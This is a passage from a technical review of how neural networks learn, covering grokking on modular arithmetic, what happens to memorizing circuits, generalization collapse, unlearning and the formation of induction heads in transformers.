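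Varma and colleagues believe the switch is usually sharp because arithmetic tasks have only two kinds of solution, an inefficient memorizer that the network learns quickly and an efficient rule that it learns slowly. They expect a language model's circuits to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. If so, a language model could replace many circuits with more efficient ones without any single replacement causing a noticeable jump.

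### Do the weights have to shrink?

The account relies on weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call its biggest limitation. Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization (a pressure toward simpler or smaller solutions). Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself exerts a weaker pressure of the same kind, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce.

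Some recent measurements fit the idea that the timing of the switch depends on how fast the weights shrink. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the parameter norm fell steadily between memorization and the start of generalization, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given network, task and strength of weight decay, grokking occurs at the same norm to within a few percent. But this threshold rose from about 49 to 63 as weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3, and from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97.

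*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) rejects weight decay as the primary explanation for the switch. They trained a teacher network until it grokked arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student network on arithmetic modulo 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. With only 20% of the table to train on, a network without a teacher failed to generalize in 30,000 iterations, but the student generalized quickly, even with no weight decay and while its weights were growing.

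A network can therefore reach the general algorithm without shrinking its weights. But the teacher's probabilities carry information that answers alone lack, so they may provide the pressure that otherwise comes from weight decay. Singh and colleagues' control supports this reading, since networks trained on 30% of the table with no teacher and no weight decay didn't grok within 15,000 iterations. The critical dataset size also applies to learning from answers alone, and a better training signal can let a network generalize from less data. Any sufficiently persistent pressure toward the general circuit seems able to replace a memorizing one, and weight decay is the best-studied example.

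### What happens at the jump

Nanda and colleagues describe the last phase as the removal of memorized material. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, think something else also happens in this phase. Their method breaks down a network's predictions into contributions from each weight, training example and training step. They applied it to a transformer that had fitted its training data by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939.

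In this analysis, memorization depended mostly on the decoder, the last layer, which turns internal activity into answers. The middle layers then developed a circular representation of the numbers. In the final phase, the decoder and the embedding (the first layer, which converts each symbol into a list of numbers) adjusted to fit that representation. On this view, test accuracy jumps partly because the outer layers become able to use the middle layers' representation.

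To test this, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first of the two layers after it from the grokked network into a network with otherwise random weights. The new network generalized within 200 steps and skipped memorization. Layers copied from step 1,539, when the original network had 400 steps still to go, also led to rapid generalization, though with slightly lower final accuracy. Putting the finished outer layers into intermediate checkpoints improved those checkpoints' predictions. These transplants are stronger evidence than the contribution scores because the researchers changed the network and observed the result. They support the claim that the general mechanism forms before the jump, but they also show that different layers complete the change at different times.

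Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found a similar lag with measurements that don't require knowing the algorithm. They divided each network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns the representation into an answer. The representation improved gradually from early in training. The readout learned faster, but before grokking its updates favored the training examples over unseen ones. This bias was much smaller in networks that learned the same tasks without grokking.

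The experiments covered modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on a few hidden positions in a string of inputs. Depending on the task and type of network, between 5% and 50% of the representation's total improvement on test examples came before test accuracy started to rise. The low end of that range looks much more like a switch than the high end, because nearly all of the improvement came after accuracy started to rise.

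Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%. At regular points, they also fitted a separate readout to the network's internal features, using only the training pairs, and never put it into the network. The readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. During that time, the network's features were good enough for the general solution, but its own final layer wasn't using them.

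If the same holds for other behaviors, a small change to the last layer could greatly alter them, because most of the preparation has already happened in earlier layers.

Chou and colleagues also found that not every delayed jump has this structure. They reexamined an earlier report of grokking on the MNIST handwritten digits, which had enlarged the network's initial weights more than fourfold and used 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Before the jump, the network's representation was getting worse, and its final accuracy of about 80% was far below the 98% that a much simpler method achieves. Under standard training the delay disappeared. The late improvement was a recovery from a poor setup rather than a switch to a general algorithm.

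### A delayed jump with nothing memorized

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced a delayed jump in networks that could not memorize. They used linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, on a task with random noise that no such sum can fit exactly. With a penalty on large weights, a network can get stuck after learning one of the task's two features, because moving toward the second in small steps raises the total of loss and penalty before lowering it. Physicists call such a state metastable.

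When the researchers deliberately started a network in this trap, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second feature. A network started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. The trapped network escaped because each update used a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise eventually pushed it over the barrier. The average wait grew exponentially as the learning rate fell, as the physics of such escapes predicts. In another run, with only 25 training samples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply toward it. This delayed drop is typical of grokking, though the network had no memorized answers to discard.

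A late jump in test performance therefore does not prove that a generalizing circuit has replaced a memorizing one. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several distinct processes. The process they describe cannot explain the best-studied case, because Nanda and colleagues computed every update from the whole training set. Their networks grokked without any batch noise to push them over a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner also had to place their networks in the trap, and their evidence for nonlinear networks is still preliminary.

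### Is grokking a phase transition?

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes the work of 2025 and 2026 as converging on the view that grokking is a quantitative phase transition. This is a stronger claim than saying the test curve is steep, because in physics a true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover stays rounded at any size.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether the switch is a phase transition or a smooth crossover. They kept one transformer design and treated the modulus, which they varied from 53 to 397, as the size of the system. For each modulus they varied the fraction of the table used for training, with 50 runs per setting. They measured how much of the trained network's internal activity was concentrated in its five strongest directions, since a network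 that has learned a compact rule should use fewer directions than one that stores separate answers. As the modulus increased, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity grew sharper and settled near a training fraction of about 0.4. Differences between runs near that point also kept growing with the modulus, whereas in a smooth crossover they would level off. A statistical comparison strongly favored a transition over the simple crossover formula they tested.

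Bi and colleagues found a sharp boundary between the amounts of data that lead to a general solution and those that don't, which fits the idea of a critical dataset size. Because they measured networks at the end of training, their result gives little evidence about how abruptly one network changes over time. The boundary is well above the critical size that Varma and colleagues estimated, which was below 1,500 of 12,769 pairs, or about 12%. Part of the difference may come from training length, since Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps, while some of Varma and colleagues' runs took millions of epochs to generalize.

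Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate the question of which solution a network should end up with from the question of when it gets there. They address the first using the local learning coefficient, which measures how many effectively distinct parameters a solution uses. The memorizing solution has a higher coefficient than the general one, so Bayesian statistics favors the general one. The timing depends on the details of optimization.

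Physical theories disagree about how the network reaches the general algorithm. Some treat grokking as a first-order transition, like boiling, in which a barrier separates two states. Others compare it to glass, which settles very slowly without crossing a barrier. Bi and colleagues saw hints of a first-order transition at their two largest moduli, but not the two distinct groups of runs that would confirm it. The flat stretch before test accuracy jumps offers another way to distinguish the theories. A network trapped behind a barrier should change little internally until it escapes, as Ersoy and Wiesner found in their trapped networks. In modular addition, however, Nanda and colleagues saw the general circuit grow for thousands of epochs before the jump, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan saw the features improve while the training loss hardly moved. In this best-studied case, the network therefore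 seems to switch gradually, even though test accuracy rises suddenly.

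## What happens to the memorizing circuit afterwards?

Weight decay shrinks the memorizing circuit during grokking, but the jump in test accuracy doesn't measure how much of the circuit is left. Training may delete it, leave a remnant too weak to affect the output, or leave it nearly intact but outweighed by the generalizing circuit's larger logits.

An example with a wrong label shows how to tell these outcomes apart. Suppose the training data give 40 as the answer to 60 + 50 modulo 97, although the correct answer is 13. The memorizing circuit raises the logit for 40, and the general circuit raises the logit for 13. If researchers switch off the general circuit and the network reproduces such wrong labels no more often than chance, the stored answers are gone. If it answers 40, the stored answer was still there but may have been weak, because even a slightly raised logit is the highest when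 no other is raised. Researchers can tell how strong it was from the logit for 40 while the general circuit is on. That logit is nearly as high as the one for 13 if the memorizing circuit is intact, and barely higher than those of other wrong answers if only a remnant is left.

The outcome depends on whether the two circuits agree on the training data. When every label is correct, they agree, so the memorizing circuit is redundant and weight decay can remove it with almost no increase in training loss. This fits Nanda and colleagues' grokked network, which did badly on its training examples when the key frequencies were removed. That result rules out an intact memorizing circuit whose output was overridden by the other circuit, but a weak remnant could have survived.

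When a training example has a wrong label, such as 40, only the memorizing circuit can produce that label, so removing the circuit raises the training loss. Weight decay can then remove the circuit only if it is strong enough to outweigh that increase.

### When the rule and the stored answers disagree

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, created this conflict deliberately. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. To fit this data, the network had to store about 1,650 arbitrary answers.

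The general algorithm uses waves, so the researchers looked for the neurons that stored answers by breaking each neuron's weights into frequencies. They then squared each frequency's share of the total energy and added up the squares. This sum, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 for a neuron that uses a single frequency, 0.1 for one that uses ten equally, and about 0.01 for one that uses all 97 equally. A high value marks a periodic neuron, which should serve the general algorithm, and a low value marks one that should store answers.

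With no weight decay, the network gave the correct answer on nearly all unseen pairs and the wrong, memorized answer on nearly all corrupted ones. Its neurons fell into two groups, one periodic and one not. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network lost the corrupted answers but still did well on unseen pairs. When they started with the most periodic, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, and the network kept the corrupted training answers longer than the correct ones. This suggests that it had come to rely on stored answers mainly where the rule failed.

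Weight decay changed the outcome in stages:

| Weight decay | Answers to corrupted examples | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Effect of removing periodic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The memorized wrong answers | Near 100% | The network keeps most memorized answers |
| 5 | Some memorized, some correct | Near 100% | The network gives more memorized answers |
| 15 | The correct answers | Near 100% | The network gives slightly more memorized answers, near the end |

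At a weight decay of 5, the periodic neurons suppressed some stored answers, since those answers reappeared once the periodic neurons were gone. The logits for the corrupted and correct answers were about equal. At 15, almost no memorizing neurons remained, although the logits still showed a small peak at the corrupted answer. The network had first fitted all its training examples and learned the rule, and then its training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, the share of correct labels.

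Networks that behave the same way can differ internally. Doshi and colleagues also tried batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's output and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Networks trained this way could also ignore the corrupted labels, but the memorizing neurons were still there. Training had given them smaller factors than it gave the periodic neurons.

At a weight decay of 20, the network reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, but then its accuracy on both training and test data fell to chance as its weights shrank toward zero. The researchers suggest that the gradients that maintain the general solution fade quickly as the weights get smaller, while weight decay continues to act. They saw this collapse only with optimizers that rescale the update to each weight, and only with certain types of neuron, including the quadratic ones used here but not the more common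 ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. Still, the collapse shows that the weight decay that removes a memorizing circuit can also destroy the general circuit that replaced it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found a similar sequence in a network with 2,000 hidden neurons, trained on 80% of the table modulo 113 with 10% of the labels corrupted. At a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned both the rule and the wrong answers. At 0.0005 it kept the rule and dropped the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. With no weight decay, it memorized everything and got almost no unseen pairs right, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network generalized. The training loss probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which rewards ever greater confidence in the training labels. Doshi and colleagues found that networks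 trained with cross-entropy needed much more regularization than those trained with squared error.

### A rule hidden under memorized answers

A memorizing circuit can also outweigh a general one in a network's output. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on half of the addition table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels corrupted. At the highest noise levels, the networks did poorly on unseen pairs and appeared not to have learned the rule.

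For each neuron, Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in its output weights and removed all other frequencies from its input and output weights. When the networks were large enough, the filtered versions answered unseen pairs almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training labels had been wrong. A network built from the removed frequencies still gave most of the corrupted answers but generalized poorly. So the original network had learned the rule during training, but the stored answers kept it from showing in the output.

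They found further support by replacing the ReLU function in trained networks with a quadratic one, without changing the weights. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, but the networks stopped giving many of the corrupted answers they had memorized. Apparently the stored answers depended on the exact shape of the function, while the rule didn't. A simpler filter also worked on a transformer, where keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the corrupted labels from 100% to 36.8%.

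Both studies found that a rule and contradictory stored answers can coexist, but they differ on how separate the two are. Doshi and colleagues concluded that each has its own group of neurons. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by the same measure of periodicity and by how strongly each could affect the output, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. This helped when few labels were wrong, but under heavy noise it helped far less than filtering did. Many neurons therefore seem to carry parts of both the rule and the stored answers.

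Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers used pruning for different purposes. Doshi and colleagues' network already handled unseen pairs well, so they only had to remove wrong answers. Liu and Lu had to uncover a rule that the full network did not express. Their filter succeeded because they knew the rule uses waves. Researchers have no comparable description of the mechanism behind most language model behaviors.

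### Can generalization collapse again?

A grokked network can lose its generalization even when the training data stay the same, unlike in ungrokking, where researchers cut the amount of data. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy slipped slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time.

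The digit experiment is weak evidence about what happens after a switch to a general algorithm. It used a small set of images and initial weights eight times the usual size, much like the setup in which Chou and colleagues traced the delayed jump in test accuracy to a poor starting point. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) provides a better test, using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% during the grokking phase and 68% after the collapse, again with perfect training accuracy. Prakash and Martin describe the fall as a return to chance, but chance on this task is below 1%. They also don't give the weight decay for this run, so the result does not establish that the collapse happens only without weight decay.

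The collapsed network differs in several respects from the network before grokking, which suggests that the old memorizing solution did not return. The same six frequency components (three mirror-image pairs) were the strongest in the transformer's embedding at every stage. They held about 28% of its energy before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% after the collapse. The general algorithm's frequencies were therefore still present, but a broad background now surrounded them. The attention heads also still favored the same numbers in the first and second positions, as they had begun to do during grokking. Before grokking, they had favored different numbers in the two positions, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum.

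The digit network also failed in a new way. The strongest pattern in its first layer looked like noise before grokking, like a smooth ring at the peak, and like a particular digit, roughly an 8, after the collapse. A few weights had become extremely large. To detect such weights, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern but keeps the sizes of the weights, and checked whether the matrix still had unusually strong directions. In the addition network, they found no such directions before the collapse and an average of nearly five per layer after it.

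This favors a new failure over a return of the old solution. But some form of memorization must have returned or persisted, because the collapsed network answered every training pair correctly while missing about a third of the unseen ones. A more direct test would compare its mistakes on unseen pairs with those it made before grokking. If it were using the same stored table, many of the mistakes should match, whereas a new failure should produce different ones.

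A follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), reports the same rise and fall in a transformer based on GPT-2. In the paper's digit experiments, weight decay reduced but did not eliminate the oversized weights and the loss of test accuracy. A network that reaches the general solution can therefore lose it later, even if its training data never change.

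### Can a grokked network forget selected examples?

Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch, is another way to find out what remains of memorization. If a grokked network stores individual examples separately from its general knowledge, unlearning should be able to erase some of them with little other damage.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. From the same training run, they took an early checkpoint, where developers would normally stop, and one from after a late rise in test accuracy, at around 500,000 steps. They then tried to make each network forget 15% or 50% of the training images in two categories. The clearest result came from a method called Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights that matter most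 for the images to be forgotten. For a ResNet, a common type of image network, and the 15% target, accuracy changed as follows:

| Network | Images to forget | Other training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, before unlearning | 86.3% | 79.3% | 73.7% |
| Early checkpoint, after unlearning | 83.6% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| Grokked, before unlearning | 100% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Grokked, after unlearning | 80.4% | 99.4% | 80.9% |

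After unlearning, the grokked network did about as well on the forgotten images as on images it had never seen, and it lost almost nothing else. This suggests that it still stored details of individual images after it generalized, in a form the method could remove separately. The early network hardly forgot anything.

Other methods gave less clear results. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original only on the images it should keep. It lowered the grokked ResNet's accuracy to 79.5% on the forgotten images, but also to 89.7% on the other training images. In a simpler network, SCRUB cut test accuracy from 65% to 28%, so that network's very low accuracy on the forgotten images reflects general damage more than selective forgetting. When 50% of the images were to be forgotten, simple gradient ascent, which reverses training on those images, left both ResNets with test accuracy of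 16% or less.

To explain the advantage, Liang and Li compared the weight changes that would improve performance on the images to be forgotten with those that would improve performance on the rest. In the early ResNet, the two sets of changes pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.999). In the grokked ResNet, the similarity was 0.426, so a change aimed at one group of images should disturb the other less.

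However, the early network had never fully fitted its training images, so it had fewer stored details to remove. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of grokking from the effects of much longer training and a complete fit. A network that had memorized every image but not yet generalized would be a better control.

Their experiment with a language model, Phi-1.5, is a less direct test of grokking. The model did not grok as a whole, so they compared facts about invented authors that it had learned early with facts it had learned late. Gradient ascent on 50 facts reduced an extraction score, which measures how easily the answers can be extracted, from about 0.60 to 0.34 for early facts, but only to 0.52 for late ones. The early facts may have been easier, and all of them came from the same trained model, so the result doesn't show what a change of mechanism does to stored facts.

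### From a memorized table to a disposition

A table of memorized sums becomes redundant once a network learns the rule, because the rule gives the same answers with smaller weights. A disposition need not become redundant. For example, knowing more about forgery does not by itself make a language model decline to help with it. The loss of correct memorized answers is therefore weak evidence that a disposition would disappear, unless the network learns another mechanism that produces the same behavior with smaller weights.

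The corrupted labels are a closer comparison, because the general rule does not produce those answers either. Doshi and colleagues kept them in the training data throughout, and with strong weight decay the network still stopped producing them. A behavior can therefore disappear even while training continues to reinforce it. But random answers take an unusual amount of capacity to keep, because each needs its own storage and none helps with any other. A single pattern, such as declining to help with forgery, can cover many requests, so removing it would reduce the weights much less.

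Random answers also can't generalize, as a disposition must by definition. A more informative experiment would teach the network a systematic exception, such as adding one to every sum that includes the number 7. Researchers could train the network through grokking and then test it on unseen pairs that include a 7. In some runs, they could remove the exception from the training data before the general circuit formed, to see whether the exception survives without further reinforcement.

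## What changes when induction heads form?

Language models go through a transition early in training when they develop induction heads, which are attention heads that copy from earlier text. These heads improve predictions on average but make some worse, unlike grokking, which leaves a network's correct memorized answers unchanged.

### A circuit in two layers

Given the sequence "blue kite red boat blue", with each word as one token, a model that has learned to copy predicts "kite" next, because "kite" followed "blue" the first time.

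A single attention head can't do this. It decides how much to read from an earlier position by comparing what the network has stored there with what it has stored at the current position. At first, the position of "kite" holds only "kite", with no sign that "blue" came before it. An earlier layer has to add that information, so the circuit needs two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it.
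2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final "blue" with these copied identities, finds the match at "kite", and raises the logit for "kite".

| Position | Token | Copied in by the previous-token head | Matches the final "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | Nothing | No |
| 2 | kite | blue | Yes |
| 3 | red | kite | No |
| 4 | boat | red | No |
| 5 | blue | boat | No |

The induction heads' copying rule works for any pair of tokens, so copying is a disposition and not a stored table of word pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified the heads by giving models random strings of tokens repeated twice and checking which heads attended to the right earlier token and raised its logit. Some of these heads also did more than copy exact tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random strings also helped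 to translate. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the earlier word whose translation came next.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1 to 2% of the way through training for large models. At the same time, the training loss showed a small bump and the models became much better at using earlier text. Until then, according to Barez and colleagues, the models had relied on token frequency and gained nothing from an earlier occurrence of the same token pair.

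Olsson and colleagues measured the model's use of earlier text, which they call in-context learning, by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The difference then stayed constant, although the mechanism behind it could still have changed later.

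In-context learning improves as induction heads form, but the timing alone doesn't show that the heads cause the improvement, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports interventions. One changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with a blend of each earlier token and the one before it, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. Another intervention switched off individual heads in small models. In those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

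"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades the strength of its evidence differently for different types of model. Most transformers contain MLP layers as well as attention layers. The MLP layers process each position separately and make the effects of switching off an attention head harder to interpret.

| Models | Induction heads produce some in-context learning | They produce most of it |
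|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model and no full set of ablations for them. Its evidence also could not rule out a common cause. The models may first learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other circuits that account for much of the in-context learning.

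Later experiments extend the causal evidence somewhat. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the training examples that most encouraged induction heads, many of them repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML code, and then retrained models with 14 to 160 million weights. Leaving out these examples made the heads form later, repeating them made the heads form earlier, and in-context learning shifted with them. Changing the same number of random examples had no such effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reduced them to chance on an artificial sequence task. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

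### Copying jumps, but other in-context learning need not

"In-context learning" also has a more common meaning, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two meanings in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Learning tasks from examples depended mainly on heads other than induction heads, though some of them had started out as induction heads. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads but not those other heads harmed this ability about as little as switching off random heads.

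Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion weights but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random string only 13% of the time, compared with 94% for an ordinary model. A model with the same number of tokens left out at random also scored 94%, so the drop wasn't due to training on fewer tokens.

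The model without copying practice never went through the sudden transition, yet it still learned tasks whose answers must come from its own knowledge, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after seeing two other countries with their capitals. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also repeated Olsson and colleagues' measurement using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model's jump disappeared. The transition therefore looks much more like the arrival of copying than the arrival of in-context learning in general.

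### Why the change is abrupt

The sudden formation of induction heads does not come from the training data. Chen and colleagues found that the influential examples were spread evenly through training, and that copying continued to develop even when they blocked learning from 95% of the examples during the critical period.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, traced the phase transition that forms induction heads to parts of the circuit that depend on each other. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with a randomly chosen label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. For a long time it split its guess between the two labels in the sequence, for 50% accuracy. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

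To find out which parts of the circuit cause the delay, the researchers used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held some of the network's internal activity at the values a finished part of the circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn from scratch. They concluded that three parts matter: the previous-token layer, the matching step and the copying step.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Course of the loss |
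|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Long plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token layer | Matching and copying | Sharper fall, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Previous-token layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

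Singh and colleagues explain the pattern with a toy model, which is easier to follow if each part is reduced to a single number. Let the strengths of the three parts be *a*, *b* and *c*, let the output be their product, and let the correct output be 1. With a loss of ½(1 − *abc*)², gradient descent increases *a* at a rate of *bc*(1 − *abc*). While *b* and *c* are small, increasing *a* hardly lowers the loss, so *a* barely grows. The same is true of the other two.

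If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.01, they need about 90 units of time to reach 0.1, another 8 to reach 0.5, and less than 2 more to reach 0.9. Meanwhile, the output rises from one millionth to 0.001, then 0.125, then 0.73. On a graph, the output looks flat for a long time and then jumps, although every part grew continuously. If *b* and *c* are 1 from the start, *a* reaches 0.9 in just over 2 units, with no plateau.

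The parts also respond to different features of the data. More distinct characters slowed the matching step, more labels slowed copying, and either change delayed the jump.

Early in this training, the first-layer heads lowered the loss by acting directly on the output. By the end, blocking that direct route reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The first layer was still essential because three of its heads now supplied the previous-token information.

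In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that must find an item's label in a list of item-label pairs. If each item is a vector of *D* numbers, the network has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 when *D* is 64. They proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent ways, so 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe the whole network at every step. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the full distribution of data, and that the data have no preferred direction.

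In the experiments, only three of the 19 became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches it, and one sends that label to the output. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly sooner.

Under further assumptions, they proved that the output connection forms first, then matching, then the previous-token step. Before the attention layers have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the list. Because that average includes the correct label, passing it to the output already lowers the loss a little. Longer lists dilute the average, and the time needed to form the whole circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved that the first attention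 layer learns before the second for a different kind of data and network, so the order isn't universal.

Muşat and colleagues' network initially answers with an average, but stops doing so once its attention focuses on the right label. The output connection that produced this behavior remains and becomes part of the induction head. A transition can therefore end a behavior but leave the mechanism behind it in place, with a new function.

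### Predictions that get worse

Olsson and colleagues examined how the transition changed predictions of individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Predictions improved where a token was followed by the same token as before. For example, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. Predictions got worse where a familiar token was followed by something new. The name "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and the models now expected "Dursley" again.

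The overall loss can still fall, as an example with invented probabilities shows. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

| Next word after a repeated "Mrs" | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dursley | 5% | 60% | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| Potter | 2% | 1% | 3.91 | 4.61 |

If "Dursley" is the next word three times out of four, the average loss falls from 3.2 to 1.5, although the model is now worse at predicting "Potter".

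Olsson and colleagues offer the passage only as an anecdote, but Şahin and colleagues found the same pattern more systematically. On tokens that copying could not predict, their ordinary model had a higher loss than the model without copying practice. They also tested both models on a task that asks for the sentiment of a text after five labeled examples. With ordinary examples, the ordinary model scored 65% and the model without copying practice scored 17%. When none of the five examples had the correct label, the ordinary model fell to 3%, while the model without copying practice scored 37%.

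This comparison probably overstates the damage from copying. The second model was trained to predict only tokens that did not complete a repeated pair, so it could learn to avoid predicting repeats. In that model, six of the ten heads best at finding the earlier match lowered the probability of the token they found, compared with two in the ordinary model. The comparison also uses two separately trained models, whereas the *Harry Potter* example follows one model through the transition.

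A model that now expects "Dursley" may still compute its older prediction, with the induction heads outweighing it. For small models, Olsson and colleagues compared the effect of switching off each head with the overall change in token losses across the transition, and the results suggested that induction heads were the main source of that change. But the comparison combined 10,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the predictions that got worse would recover if the heads were switched off.

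Unexpected words like "Potter" stayed in the training data, and the model still incurred a loss on each one. Induction heads formed anyway because they lowered the loss more on other tokens. With the invented numbers above, copying lowers the average loss as long as more than about 22% of the repeated tokens have the same continuation as before. Continued training did not protect the older predictions, just as it had not protected the corrupted labels in the addition experiments, but here the cause was gains on other tokens rather than weight decay.

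## Do later stages build on earlier structure or overwrite it?

A language model learns which tokens usually follow which before it forms induction heads, and it keeps learning long afterwards. Each new mechanism may use earlier ones as parts, repurpose their weights, or develop alongside them.

### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages without first deciding what the network should be learning. They tracked the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Cullen and colleagues applied to grokking, and marked a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing. Then they checked what the network had learned in each stage. Their language model had two layers of attention heads, no MLP layers and about 3 million weights.

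| Training steps | What the language model learns |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | To use each token's position, and to predict common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To form previous-token heads, the first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | To form induction heads, which complete the circuit |
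| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which started from different random weights. In three of the runs, the last stage split into several.

In this sequence, the induction circuit built on structure that formed earlier. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the network's internal activity. This happened before the model could copy, and before its outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed.

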